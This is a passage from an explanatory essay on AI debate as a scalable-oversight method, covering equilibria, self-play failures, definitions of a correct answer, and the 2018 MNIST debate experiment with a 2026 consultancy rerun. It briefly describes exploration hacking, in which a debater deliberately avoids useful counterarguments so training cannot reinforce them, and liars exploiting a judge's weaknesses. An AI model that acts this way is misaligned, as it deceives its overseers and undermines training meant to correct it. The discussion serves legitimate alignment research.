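The calculation with m suggests that such ties could easily happen. Suppose a policy will create 10,000 jobs and both debaters say 11,000. Alice could switch to 10,000, but the judge can hardly tell which figure is better, so she might win only 52 of 100 debates against Bob. That gives her little incentive to switch, and noise in the verdicts may obscure even that. A claim of 50,000 jobs should be much easier to beat, so debate may be better at removing large errors than small ones.

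*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* describes a model in which debaters can all agree on something false. The debaters take turns choosing between two answers, each after hearing the earlier choices. If they all agree, the judge accepts their answer and picks a winner at random. Otherwise, each debater presents evidence for its answer, and the judge adds up the evidence without considering why the debaters chose that evidence. The debaters mainly want to win, but they also care very slightly whether the judge reaches the right answer.

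With two debaters, the outcome depends on which answer is easier to support. Suppose it is the true one. If the first debater lies, the second can win by telling the truth, so the first tells the truth. The second would lose by lying, so it agrees. If the false answer is slightly easier to support, both debaters lie for the same reason. In both cases, the judge sees the debaters agree without arguing.

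With three debaters, two can outvote one, and a small difference in the quality of the evidence no longer matters. The debaters then all tell the truth if they slightly prefer the judge to be right, and all lie if they slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, so adding a third debater can make the outcome better or worse. However, debaters in this model can only present evidence for their own side, while the 2018 proposal relies on their being able to refute each other's evidence.

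### What self-play can and cannot guarantee

Self-play makes the debaters equally able, but one of them speaks first, which could give one of them an advantage. Irving and colleagues note that researchers could measure any such advantage and correct for it, for instance by having the debaters speak simultaneously or by running each debate twice, once in each order.

In general, self-play is not guaranteed to settle on optimal play. In 2018, Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why it should, and they described a cycle that might occur in debate. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out lies. Once nobody lies, they forget how to point lies out. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

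Agreement between debaters would make this forgetting more likely. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a version of the game that lets honest players concede at once, but raises the concern that early resignations would leave little training data for the later stages, where debaters practise answering dishonest objections.

A player can improve at each step without ever reaching optimal play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always switches to whatever beats the opponent's latest habit will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and will never settle on playing each move equally often. Researchers sometimes try to prevent such cycles by training against a pool of opponents from different stages of training. This isn't guaranteed to work, and it isn't always necessary, since later versions of AlphaGo did without the pool that the first version used.

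Lechner and colleagues describe two earlier papers with learning rules that guarantee the debaters' play, averaged over all of training, approaches an equilibrium. But people would normally use the final network, whose play could be at any point in a cycle. Those papers also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

Lechner and colleagues' own example shows a different way training can go wrong. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. The proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments. The judge gives the correct verdict if the argument is sound, whatever the responder says, but believes the responder if the argument is unsound. Neither debater knows at first which answer is right or which argument is sound. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, keeps using them until it loses, then tries another combination.

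A responder that always agrees with the proposer is as good as any other if responders are judged by their worst-case loss. In the worst case, the proposer uses the sound argument for the right answer every time, and every responder loses every round. But there is a one in four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. Against a responder that always agrees, it then wins every round and never changes its answer. On average, at least a quarter of all answers are therefore wrong, however long training continues.

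Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that a debater could have avoided, known as regret. The best responder then contradicts every answer, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, after which it is always right. In another example, even debaters who minimise regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They conclude that training with cooperating agents deserves more attention. But cooperation seems to succeed too easily here, because the cooperating debaters already have the goal of finding the right answer, and giving AI systems that goal is the problem debate was meant to solve.

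The responder who always agrees is rather artificial, because in ordinary training it would start to win as soon as it tried contradicting the proposer. But it may never try, and Buhl and colleagues regard this as a major gap in their own argument. Training may reach a local equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by a small change, although a very different strategy would do better. This can look like success, since returns from further training also diminish when training has succeeded.

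The researchers are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. With one network playing both sides, neither debater would raise those counterarguments, and a lie they would refute would keep winning. The researchers write that they don't currently know how to rule this out, though they are optimistic about finding ways.

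Training results are encouraging on a narrower point, which is whether accuracy holds up as training continues. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model gives the verdicts that people would otherwise give. With debate, accuracy took longer to peak but then stayed there instead of declining. It rose more slowly partly because the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training with several players stable.

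They also checked whether the debaters were still changing by playing saved copies of Alice against copies of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. A steady win rate between Alice and Bob isn't enough to show that they have stopped changing, because both may be changing at the same pace. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until roughly 25%, after which play seems to have mostly stabilised. This is some evidence against the cycle of forgetting, at least in that setting, but stable play could still be a local equilibrium.

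One could test for this by giving Bob an advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover in their game, so that the prover always learns against a nearly optimal reply. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice after training and continuing to train Bob alone. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she has no weakness for Bob to find, though the evidence is weaker if Bob is also holding back.

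## The judge's verdict after an ideal debate as a definition of the correct answer

The argument that optimal play is honest assumes that some answers are true whatever the judge thinks of them. This is obvious for the number of primes below 16, which anyone can count. It is less obvious for "Should we interview Eve?", and there is nowhere to look up what the whole world should do next. One way around this problem is to define an answer as correct if this judge would accept it after a debate in which both sides play perfectly.

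Irving and colleagues never explicitly define the correct answer as the judge's verdict after an ideal debate, but they have a reason to want such a definition. They admit that they have no prior definition of honesty or deception. They see an advantage in a game that doesn't reward anyone for fooling the human, partly because "we do not know what that means a priori". Without a prior definition of fooling a judge, it is tempting to say that a judge has not been fooled if no further argument would change the verdict.

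Irving came closer to the definition in his interview with the Future of Life Institute, where he started from what a person would conclude after thinking about a question very carefully for a very long time. He called this a definition of sorts, but a strange one, because nobody can think for that long. He hoped to replace it with something that would serve as both a definition and a training algorithm, and debate was one candidate.

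### Fixed truth and the ideal verdict

Kovařík and Carey take the opposite approach and define the truth before the debate begins. In their model, the debaters know the state of the world, and a function τ gives the distance of each possible answer from the truth. If the question is which restaurant to visit, τ could measure how dissatisfied one would be at each, so even a matter of taste has a right answer in advance. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. Debate can therefore fail even when both sides play perfectly. In a simple version of the model, where debaters can only reveal single features of the world, the error can reach the maximum possible value.

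Now suppose that the verdict after an ideal debate defines the correct answer. Let v(a, b) be the expected score of a debater who opens with answer a against answer b when both sides argue perfectly. Answer a is then correct if v(a, b) is at least zero for every rival b. But an answer that no rival beats is also, by definition, an optimal opening. The claim that the correct answer is the best one to open with therefore holds for any judge, even one who always prefers the longer answer, and carries no information about the world.

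The debate about primes shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose the judge is convinced that 15 is prime and can't be persuaded otherwise. Alice can safely open with seven, because wherever Bob steers her, she can end with a claim the judge accepts. If she opens with six and keeps telling the truth, Bob steers her to 15, she says that it isn't prime, and she loses. She also loses if she splits the six any other way. Perfect play therefore gives the answer seven, which is one more than the true number of primes below 16, but the ideal-verdict definition counts it as correct and the debate as a complete success.

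Nobody would accept a judge's verdict as the definition of whether a number is prime, so this definition can at best apply to questions that have no independent check. But it is hard to trust a definition on those questions when it fails on ones people can check. It therefore makes sense to try debate on checkable questions first, as Irving proposed. To test debate on questions of value, he told the Future of Life Institute, "you need to have a source of truth". For example, one could find two experts who agree on an answer and flip a coin to decide which of them can win only by lying.

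His other suggestion requires knowing only part of the truth. He described an experiment in which researchers sent employers pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks than applicants with black-sounding names. We can know that two identical résumés deserve the same answer without knowing whether either applicant deserves an interview. So if a debater can win by exploiting the name, we know that debate has failed.

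The two accounts also differ when an answer is true but nobody can argue for it. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski, who wrote the essay, asked what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish, a debater who says "fish" will still lose to one who asks how they know. Rohin Shah replied that by a correct answer he meant something like what people would justifiably believe given lots of time to reflect, so here the correct answer is that nobody can tell. That does seem to be what an AI system ought to say. But this definition makes the ideal verdict a standard of justified belief, which can differ from the truth.

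Demski and Shah discussed whether every question with a correct answer has a tree of steps that a person could check. Demski pointed out that this claim becomes uninteresting if "correct" just means that an honest argument for the answer could convince a person, because it is then true by definition.

### Ideal observers and endless copies

Ideal-observer theories in moral philosophy similarly define an action as right if an impartial observer who knew all the relevant facts would approve of it. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises a question about the gods that also applies to this observer: does the observer approve of an action because it is right, or is the action right because the observer approves? If the observer only detects what is right, something other than the approval must make it right. If the approval makes it right, the observer cannot be mistaken, and what is right depends on how the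 theory describes the observer.

In an ideal debate, the debaters are perfectly skilled at winning, but the judge is still an ordinary person, with the ignorance and bias that an ideal observer lacks. The judge also hears only the one line of argument that the debaters choose. Defining the correct answer as the judge's verdict is therefore as circular as an ideal-observer theory, and it lacks that theory's safeguards.

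*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* comes closer to an ideal observer. Irving and Askell imagine helping a person to avoid their biases, giving them all the knowledge in the world and letting them think for as long as they like. They suggest that one could define alignment as the answer the person would then give. They call this reflective equilibrium, which philosophers also use to mean the point at which someone's intuitions and general principles fit together. They admit that the idea may not be well defined for real people, and quote Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational entity inside an error-prone shell. If Sugden is right, it is unclear whose answer would be left after removing the errors.

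Christiano's version is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). A person receives a question and can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same with their parts, and so on without end. The resulting answer is supposed to be extremely good, and some researchers treat it as a gold standard. If they are right, a proof that debate approximates HCH would be reassuring. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski is unsure whether HCH deserves this status and whether debate approximates it.

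HCH and an ideal debate can also disagree. In HCH, the person has to think of the right subquestions, while in a debate they only have to recognise a good argument. Irving imagined a group of people who assess a résumé, don't want to be racist, and never think to ask whether the name is influencing them. However finely they divide the question, the bias can get into every part, but a debater could point it out. On the other hand, debaters choose every statement for its effect on the judge, while nobody in HCH needs to be trying to win. If the two ideals gave different answers, choosing between them would require a third standard.

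Wei Dai raises a problem for any such definition in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). In mathematics, a proof settles a dispute, perhaps after a few more rounds of finding and fixing flaws. Philosophy looks more like an endless debate, and possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough for all of its questions. Wei Dai compares it to a machine that can keep editing its output. The machine counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops at the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether the current output is final.

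The verdict may depend on the length of the ideal debate, so someone has to choose that length. The judge might favour Bali after six perfect statements, Alaska after eight and Bali again after a hundred. One could instead define the correct answer as the one the judge settles on as debates get longer. But there may be no such answer, and if there is one, people may not be able to tell when they have reached it.

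### Hard cases

Two reasonable judges could hear the same ideal debate and rule differently. This is harmless for a question like "Where should I go on vacation?", because the answer depends on who is asking. But Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good, even at reflective equilibrium. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) also points out that philosophers who carefully fit their intuitions to their theories can endorse different results. If the ideal verdict defines the correct answer, each judge's verdict is correct for that judge. Then a person who thinks insects matter morally and a person who thinks they don't would not actually be disagreeing, which is hard to believe.

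Letting the judges vote doesn't solve this. Irving mentioned a standard result about voting that applies to Eve's case. Suppose she should get an interview only if she has the skills and would take the job.

| | Has the skills? | Would take the job? | Interview her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

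The majority can be inconsistent even though every judge is consistent, as happens here. If the judges vote on the interview itself, Eve doesn't get one. But if Alice argues for the interview in a debate, Bob has to dispute one of her two premises. The judges then vote on that premise, and Alice wins. The alternative is to let each person reach reflective equilibrium separately and combine the results afterwards, but Irving thought this could be disastrous if one picked the wrong person. He thought some hybrid was probably necessary but didn't know what it would be.

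The judge's verdict can depend on who speaks last. Suppose the question is how likely something is, and perfect play leaves the judge at 30% when the debater arguing for a low figure speaks last, but at 70% when the debater arguing for a high figure does. In the simple model that Kovařík and Carey analyse, every answer from 30% to 70% is then optimal to give. Whatever the true figure is, at least one of these answers is off by 20 points or more. Kovařík and Carey propose a common-sense test that if reversing the order makes a big difference, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth.

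If the ideal verdict defines the truth, the verdict cannot be wrong, and a question whose verdict depends on who speaks last has two correct answers. One could repair the definition by counting an answer as correct only if it wins in both speaking orders. Some questions would then have no correct answer, which is at least better than having two that conflict. The repair also makes the definition less empty, because people could see a debate fail without knowing the truth. But passing this test is weak evidence that an answer is true, because a judge who believes that 15 is prime will believe it whoever speaks last.

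A debate between perfect debaters may be a worse guide to the truth than an ordinary one. Demski supposes, in the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, that misleading replies always exist but are harder to find than honest ones. If so, perfect debaters would always find them, and whoever spoke last would win. Debaters of moderate skill might do better, because they would find honest replies more often than misleading ones.

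Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as someone who reasons correctly from the wrong starting point. Suppose a judge sees an applicant's name, Eve, and gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance of being suitable. The debate then produces evidence that is 100 times likelier if she is suitable than if she isn't. This judge ends up at about 9%, while a judge who started at even odds ends up at about 99%. If there is a fixed truth about Eve's suitability, we can ask which judge is closer to it, but if the verdict after an ideal debate defines the correct answer, turning Eve down is correct for the prejudiced judge.

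A defender could answer that the prejudiced judge probably also believes that names shouldn't matter, and that a perfect debater would point out the conflict. Irving's "highest level hope" was similar, that people have flaws but are willing to be corrected. This answer works only if the judge cares more about being fair than about the prejudice. Otherwise, the prejudice is part of the definition of the correct answer.

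A judge does not always need to understand the concepts in a debate to decide it. Irving and colleagues describe a dispute about a proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, in which the judge does not know what a free functor is. But if both debaters agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, the judge only has to follow the form of the argument to conclude that the free functor is unique too.

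They are more worried about concepts that nobody can handle so mechanically. For instance, a judge may need to understand probabilistic reasoning to weigh several lines of evidence correctly. More advanced arguments might rely on methods that no human yet understands, and a debater would first have to convince the judge that these methods are sound, which may be impossible. Wei Dai made a related point in the online discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues. For Alice to show that she was as careful as her resources allowed, the judge needs some notion of correct reasoning, and the ideal verdict has to include that notion from the start.

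A person who thought about a question for years might acquire the missing concepts. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state that changes how one does both. Wei Dai doubts that anyone can be confident of avoiding disaster by training a model only to evaluate ideas and then searching for the ones it rates highest. Debate before a model trained to stand in for the judge seems similar, since it tests arguments against people's current standards and leaves out how years of reflection might change those standards.

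### A target for training

The best defence of the ideal verdict is that it was meant as a training target, not a theory of truth. Irving and Askell distinguish between training AI systems to do what people consider good and training them to do what is objectively good. They take no position on whether an objective good exists, but argue that it isn't yet available as a training target. Verdicts are available, because developers can run debates and ask people who won. A developer can aim for them without believing that they define truth, much as a doctor can try to lower a patient's blood pressure without believing that lower blood pressure defines health.

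This answers the charge of circularity. But if the verdict is only a target, the definition leaves open whether debaters who hit it are honest. Anyone who argues that the correct answer wins by definition, and that trained debaters will therefore tell the truth, is using "correct" to mean first the verdict of an ideal debate and then the true answer.

The target must also remain good under a determined search for whatever scores best. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* discusses the danger that the option a person rates highest is still terrible, even if one has a perfect model of that person. Stuart Armstrong's "No Indescribable Hellworld" hypothesis, which offers some hope, holds that whenever a state of the world would violate our values, there is a way to explain to us why. This is fairly plausible for values, because otherwise it is hard to say in what sense they would be *our* values.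 Demski considers the hypothesis neither clearly true nor clearly false. A commenter added that people must also be able to see that the explanation applies to the case in front of them. The hypothesis is much less appealing for plain facts, since a badly designed bridge will fall down whether or not anyone can explain the fault to us.

Irving seems to treat the ideal verdict only as a target. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would not trust reflective equilibrium if it concluded that people should lock in their present values because they are great, so he has some other standard by which he would reject the verdict. His safeguard is to let debaters win by admitting that a question is too dangerous or too uncertain to decide, so that people can put it off. He acknowledged that this relies on the very strong assumption that it is safe to be slow about such decisions. It also relies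 on judges accepting "we don't know" from one debater when the other offers a convincing answer.

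## The digit experiment: six pixels and a weak classifier

The one machine-learning experiment in the 2018 paper fits Irving's advice to try debate first on checkable questions. Two programs disagree about which digit a picture shows, and the judge sees only a few of the picture's pixels. The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. The researchers know the right answer for every picture, so they can count how often the correct answer wins.

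### The rules of the digit game

The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained in advance to name a digit from six random pixels, or from four in a second version. They used only non-black pixels, which lie on the pen stroke because MNIST digits are white on black. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. Blind guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

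The debaters see the whole image. One has to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both name their digits and then take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until the judge has seen six (or four). The judge gives every digit a score, but only the scores of the two named digits count, and the debater whose digit has the higher score wins.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, the picture shows a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have nothing, and the judge decides on 5.

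Debate is meant for AI systems that are more capable than their judges, but in 2018 most systems were still less capable than people. The researchers therefore hid pixels from the judge, so that the debaters had more knowledge in place of greater ability. The whole image represents an argument too long for a person to read, and each pixel represents a single statement.

### Ten thousand trial games per move

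A search program, with no training, chose the debaters' moves. A digit with 100 non-black pixels allows about 860 billion sequences of six, so the program couldn't try them all. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations (called rollouts) and concentrates on the moves that look promising, while still sometimes trying neglected ones. Before each move, the program ran 10,000 rollouts and used the judge to score the end of each one. It then played the move it had tried most often.

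To find the best lie, the researchers played nine games for every picture, one for each false digit. The liar won the picture if any of the nine lies succeeded. Because the search is partly random, the best of nine lies will sometimes win by luck, so they played each game with three random seeds and averaged the results. Without the averaging, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels falls only slightly, from 88.9% to 87.7%.

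The program had full access to the judge, even on the test pictures, so it represented debaters who know the judge extremely well. This is a demanding test of the judge, but the debaters were not trained, so the experiment gives no evidence that self-play would find good moves. Kovařík and Carey mention that Kovařík trained an image classifier with debate in 2019.

### What precommitment adds

The researchers also ran the game without precommitment. In this version, the liar doesn't name a digit, the judge picks the highest-scoring of the ten digits, and the liar wins if that pick is wrong.

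| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | honest debater | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | honest debater | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Comparing 59.4% with 88.9% is reasonable, even though the judge alone has to choose among ten digits and the judge of a debate only between two, because Bob has to beat all nine lies to win a picture. If the pixels were random and the same in all nine games, he would do that exactly when the true digit had the highest of the ten scores, which is also when the judge alone gets the picture right.

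Precommitment adds 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four, because it lets Bob choose different pixels for different lies. Against a 6 he shows the top right corner, but against another digit he may need to show something else. Without precommitment, he has to defend the 5 against all nine alternatives with the same two or three pixels, while Alice can wait to see what he reveals before steering the judge towards whichever wrong digit now looks most plausible. In the digit game, it is much easier to find a reply to a particular lie than a single strategy that beats every liar.

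The rule is easy to enforce when there are only ten possible answers. A debater who answers in ordinary language could start with a vague answer and decide later what it meant, which would restore some of the liar's advantage.

Moving second is also an advantage. The judge sees only the pixels, not who revealed them or in what order. Suppose the player who moves first has a strategy that always wins. The second player can copy it by choosing each pixel as if they hadn't yet seen the opponent's latest one, and the judge ends up with the same pixels as if the order had been reversed. (This ignores cases where the opponent has already revealed the pixel the second player wants.) The second player can also do better than copying, since they know the latest move. Without precommitment, moving second gains the honest debater 14 points with six pixels and 17 with four. Precommitment reduces this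 advantage to about three points.

### Eights and nines

The liar still wins 11.1% of the six-pixel games, mostly by claiming that the digit is an 8 or a 9. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. By contrast, when the judge works alone from random pixels, its mistakes follow no obvious pattern.

Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that debaters can reveal only non-black pixels. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 has them, plus a few more, so nearly everything Bob can point to in a 5 would also be expected in an 8. Bob can see the best evidence against the 8, which is the gap on the left where the lower loop should close, but the rules don't let him show it.

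Letting the debaters reveal black pixels might fix this. The problem is harder to fix in ordinary arguments, where people often have to show that something doesn't exist, such as a document nobody wrote.

### Pixels cannot lie

A debater in this game can lie only when it names a digit, because every pixel it reveals afterwards is genuine. Alice wins by choosing real pixels that give a false impression, so the experiment tests whether Bob can answer misleading truths with better-chosen ones, but not whether he can answer invented facts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that discusses debate among other approaches, calls the results promising but asks whether the central assumption holds for statements that are harder to check. It also asks whether people could still judge accurately if the debaters were better than they are at persuasion and deception.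 The digit game can't answer the second question, because its judge is a network that scores pixels and can't be swayed by flattery or attachment to its own opinions.

The researchers also decided in advance who would lie. They argue that if the honest debater beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. This argument applies to each picture separately and holds only where every lie loses. On about one picture in nine, some lie wins, so a debater who was free to choose and knew the judge this well would do best to lie on those pictures and tell the truth on the rest.

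Another problem is that the researchers compared debate only with showing the judge random pixels. A more realistic alternative is to ask a single AI for an answer and whatever evidence it chooses to give, and have the judge decide without hearing from an opponent. Researchers call this consultancy. If it worked as well as debate, the second debater would be unnecessary. Irving and colleagues, who called their experiments "quite preliminary", didn't test it.

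### The 2026 rerun

A 2026 rerun, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, adds this comparison. It uses MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), plus a "whitened" version of each, for six variants in total. In the whitened versions, the researchers removed the simple statistical differences between the classes, so that only subtler patterns distinguish them.

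Each picture is divided into 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them. There are only 58,905 ways to choose the four cells, so a computer can calculate perfect play exactly instead of estimating it by tree search, at least when the judge stays the same.

A consultant looks for the answer and cells that together get the highest score from the judge, and presents them. In the basic version of debate, Alice names an answer, then she and Bob each choose two cells. Alice tries to raise the judge's score for her answer, and Bob tries to lower it. They either take turns cell by cell, or Alice shows both of hers first.

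Alice and the consultant each choose the answer most likely to convince the judge, whether true or false, and neither is assigned to lie. The researchers can therefore measure how often the chosen answer is correct, which they call selection accuracy. They also report judge accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the right class after seeing the cells. Selection accuracy matters more for the 2018 proposal because users of a trained system would normally take the opening answer and skip the debate.

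The rerun also uses quantilizers to vary how strongly the players optimize. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the best ones, say the top 10%. Picking from a smaller share, such as the top 1%, means stronger optimization, while picking from all the options is the same as acting at random. Quantilizers are appealing for safety because their expected harm is limited. One that picks from the top 10% makes no option more than ten times as likely as random choice would, so its expected harm is at most ten times that of acting at random.

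### Against a fixed judge

The researchers first used a judge like the one from 2018, trained on random cells and then left unchanged. The table gives selection accuracy when the players try as hard as possible, except in the column where the cells are random.

| Pictures | Random cells | Consultancy | Debate, cell by cell | Classifier that sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
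| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

As the consultant gets stronger, its answers get worse, by 3.1 points on ordinary MNIST and by 22.8 on the whitened version. Often, one of the 58,905 selections makes the judge very confident of a false answer. A weak consultant rarely finds that selection, but a strong one does and names the false answer. In debate, Bob chooses half the cells and can usually spoil such a selection. Debate at full strength therefore scores between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting level, and 4.8 to 22.9 points above consultancy.

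*My personal research agenda version 1*, an earlier post with a very similar MNIST experiment, reports about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy, and treats these results as validating the basic setup.

The results with random cells make this less impressive. A consultant that has to show random cells can't pick misleading ones, so its best choice is the answer that the judge favours on average over all possible selections. On MNIST, the judge is right 60.6% of the time when it sees a single random selection, but the answer it favours on average is right 93.5% of the time. Even at the best strength for each variant, debate between equally strong players is more accurate than choosing this answer by at most 2.9 percentage points, and by less than one point on four of the six variants.

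The researchers conclude that Bob mainly keeps Alice away from the rare selections that fool the judge. They compare this to regularisation, a term for techniques that stop a model from exploiting quirks in its data. The theorem in the 2018 paper relies on a different mechanism, in which the exchange between the debaters lets a judge settle questions it could never settle alone.

This description of the result seems slightly ungenerous. Keeping a powerful system from exploiting the judge's weaknesses is a large part of what people want from debate, and one can't simply ask a superhuman adviser not to exploit them. Averaging over random evidence is also rarely an option outside of pictures. The researchers point out that random lines from a book are very unlikely to answer a specific question. Still, if this is how debate helps, its value depends on the judge having weaknesses that the opponent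 can compensate for, and that value might disappear with a better judge.

The researchers also varied each debater's strength separately. A stronger Bob made Alice's choice of answer slightly more honest on nearly all variants, but it also made the judge less accurate. A strong Bob would therefore help users who take only the opening answer, but might not help those who rely on the judge's verdict.

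### When the judge learns too

Irving and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed. Training it together with the debaters would require knowing the right answers, and debate is meant to work without them. In the rerun, the researchers train the judge with the debaters anyway, because the theory assumes a judge whose only limit is computing power. They accept that this isn't a realistic way to use debate, since one can train human judges only to a limited extent. But if debate beats consultancy only when the judge has never learned to deal with selected evidence, it doesn't win for the reason the theory gives.

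At each step of this training, the players searched for their best moves against the current judge. The researchers then adjusted the judge slightly towards the right answer. Consultancy and debate were each allowed 1,296 search trials per picture. In the more realistic design, the judge could also see which answer Alice or the consultant had named.

Debate's advantage then disappeared. On MNIST, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best version of debate 94.1%. On whitened FashionMNIST, one version of debate was ahead by 0.8 points. In a separate run on CIFAR10 with a smaller search, debate led by about one point, which the researchers estimate is not statistically significant. Debates in which the players took turns showing one cell scored about five points lower on MNIST, and nine lower on whitened FashionMNIST, than debates in which each player showed two cells at once. The researchers found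 no clear explanation for this.

The judges had mostly learned to believe whatever answer they were given. This works as long as a judge stops believing an answer when the cells show it is false, because the player then does best by naming the true answer most of the time. A consultant has the same incentive, so Bob can add little.

The researchers trained other judges on selected cells in shuffled order to check whether the judge benefits from knowing who revealed what. When the judge couldn't see the named answer, knowing this raised accuracy on MNIST from 87.0% to 92.3% if each player showed two cells at once, and from 73.7% to 85.2% if they took turns. When the judge could see the answer, it made almost no difference.

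Debate arguably has a handicap here. There are only four cells, and debate gives two of them to someone trying to undermine the answer, while the consultant gets all four. The researchers reply, fairly, that a good method should do better with the same amount of information, but they also suggest trying three cells for Alice and one for Bob. The handicap is probably smaller in a written debate, where an objection doesn't usually take up half the space for evidence.

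Training the judge can also fail badly. In one design, the researchers trained it only to say whether Alice's answer was correct. For ten of the thirteen judges, selection accuracy dropped to about 10%, the same as guessing, although the judge's own error kept falling. Presumably a judge can do well at this task by correctly predicting that Alice will be wrong, which gives her no incentive to be right.

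### When both debaters name the same digit

In the basic version of the rerun, Bob only criticises Alice's answer. In another version, which is closer to the 2018 rules, Bob also names an answer after hearing Alice's, and her payoff is the judge's score for her answer minus the score for his. If Alice names the right digit and every other digit would lose to it, Bob's best option is to name the same digit. The payoff is then zero whichever cells the judge sees, so neither debater has a reason to reveal one cell rather than another.

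This lowered the MNIST accuracy of judges who couldn't see the named answers to about 58%, slightly below the 60.6% that the fixed judge achieved with random cells. Alice's answers were still right 89 to 94% of the time.

Irving is right that nothing after a truthful tie matters to a user who only wants the answer. But it does matter to a judge who has to reach a verdict on the evidence, because debaters who agree have no reason to produce good evidence. This problem didn't appear in the other design, where judges could see the answers and did about as well under this rule as under any other.

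Forcing the debaters to disagree would avoid the problem, but outside of digits nobody has a good way to measure whether two answers are really different. The researchers instead propose that Bob name his answer only after all the cells are visible. He still has to commit to an answer, so he can't only criticize, and Alice, who can't count on a tie, has to show good evidence. With this rule, judges who couldn't see the answers reached 87.8% when each player showed two cells at once and 81.4% when they took turns. But only Alice precommits to an answer, so a lying Bob can adapt his to what the judge has seen, which gave liars a large advantage in 2018.

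### Where the 2018 gain came from

The rerun comes close to reproducing the 2018 result. With a fixed judge and ordinary MNIST digits, judge accuracy rises from 60.6% with random cells to between 88.8% and 89.9% after a debate, compared with a rise from 59.4% to 88.9% in 2018. But with a consultant at full strength instead of a debate, it rises to 90.4%. Most of the 2018 gain may well have come from letting someone who sees the whole image choose the pixels, and little of it from the contest between the debaters. This is an inference, since the two games differ in their details, but random pixels were a very weak baseline.

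Irving and colleagues explained their result by saying that a picture is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. If so, a single adviser who only wants to be believed will also usually name the right digit, so the explanation is as much a reason to expect honesty from one adviser as from two opponents.

Having Bob as an opponent made Alice's choice of answer more accurate. On ordinary MNIST, her choice was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the consultant. The 2018 experiment couldn't have found this, because its debaters didn't choose what to argue for. Ordinary MNIST is also the variant on which an opponent helps least. On whitened FashionMNIST, the gap at full strength is nearly 23 points, so a consultancy condition in 2018 might have made debate look useless on digits and very useful on another dataset.

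The digit game gives the players an advantage over the judge in knowledge rather than in reasoning. A judge with unlimited computing power who saw only four cells would not need arguments, since it could already work out everything that follows from those cells. Arguments help a judge who has the evidence but can't think it through. The researchers behind the rerun therefore suspect that debate is most useful for problems that are hard to reason about, and the digit game has no such problems. They tried a minimal form of argument, in which the players could attach a one-bit signal to each cell and the judge could learn what the signals meant. The players mostly used the signals to repeat the answer they had already given, and accuracy hardly changed.

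## The cat-or-dog game with human players

In May 2018 OpenAI put a game online in which people play the two debaters and the judge. The debaters can say whatever they like, whereas the players in the digit experiment could only reveal pixels. Both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One argues for the animal in the picture and the other for the wrong animal. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing the liar at random, because otherwise both players might prefer to tell the truth.

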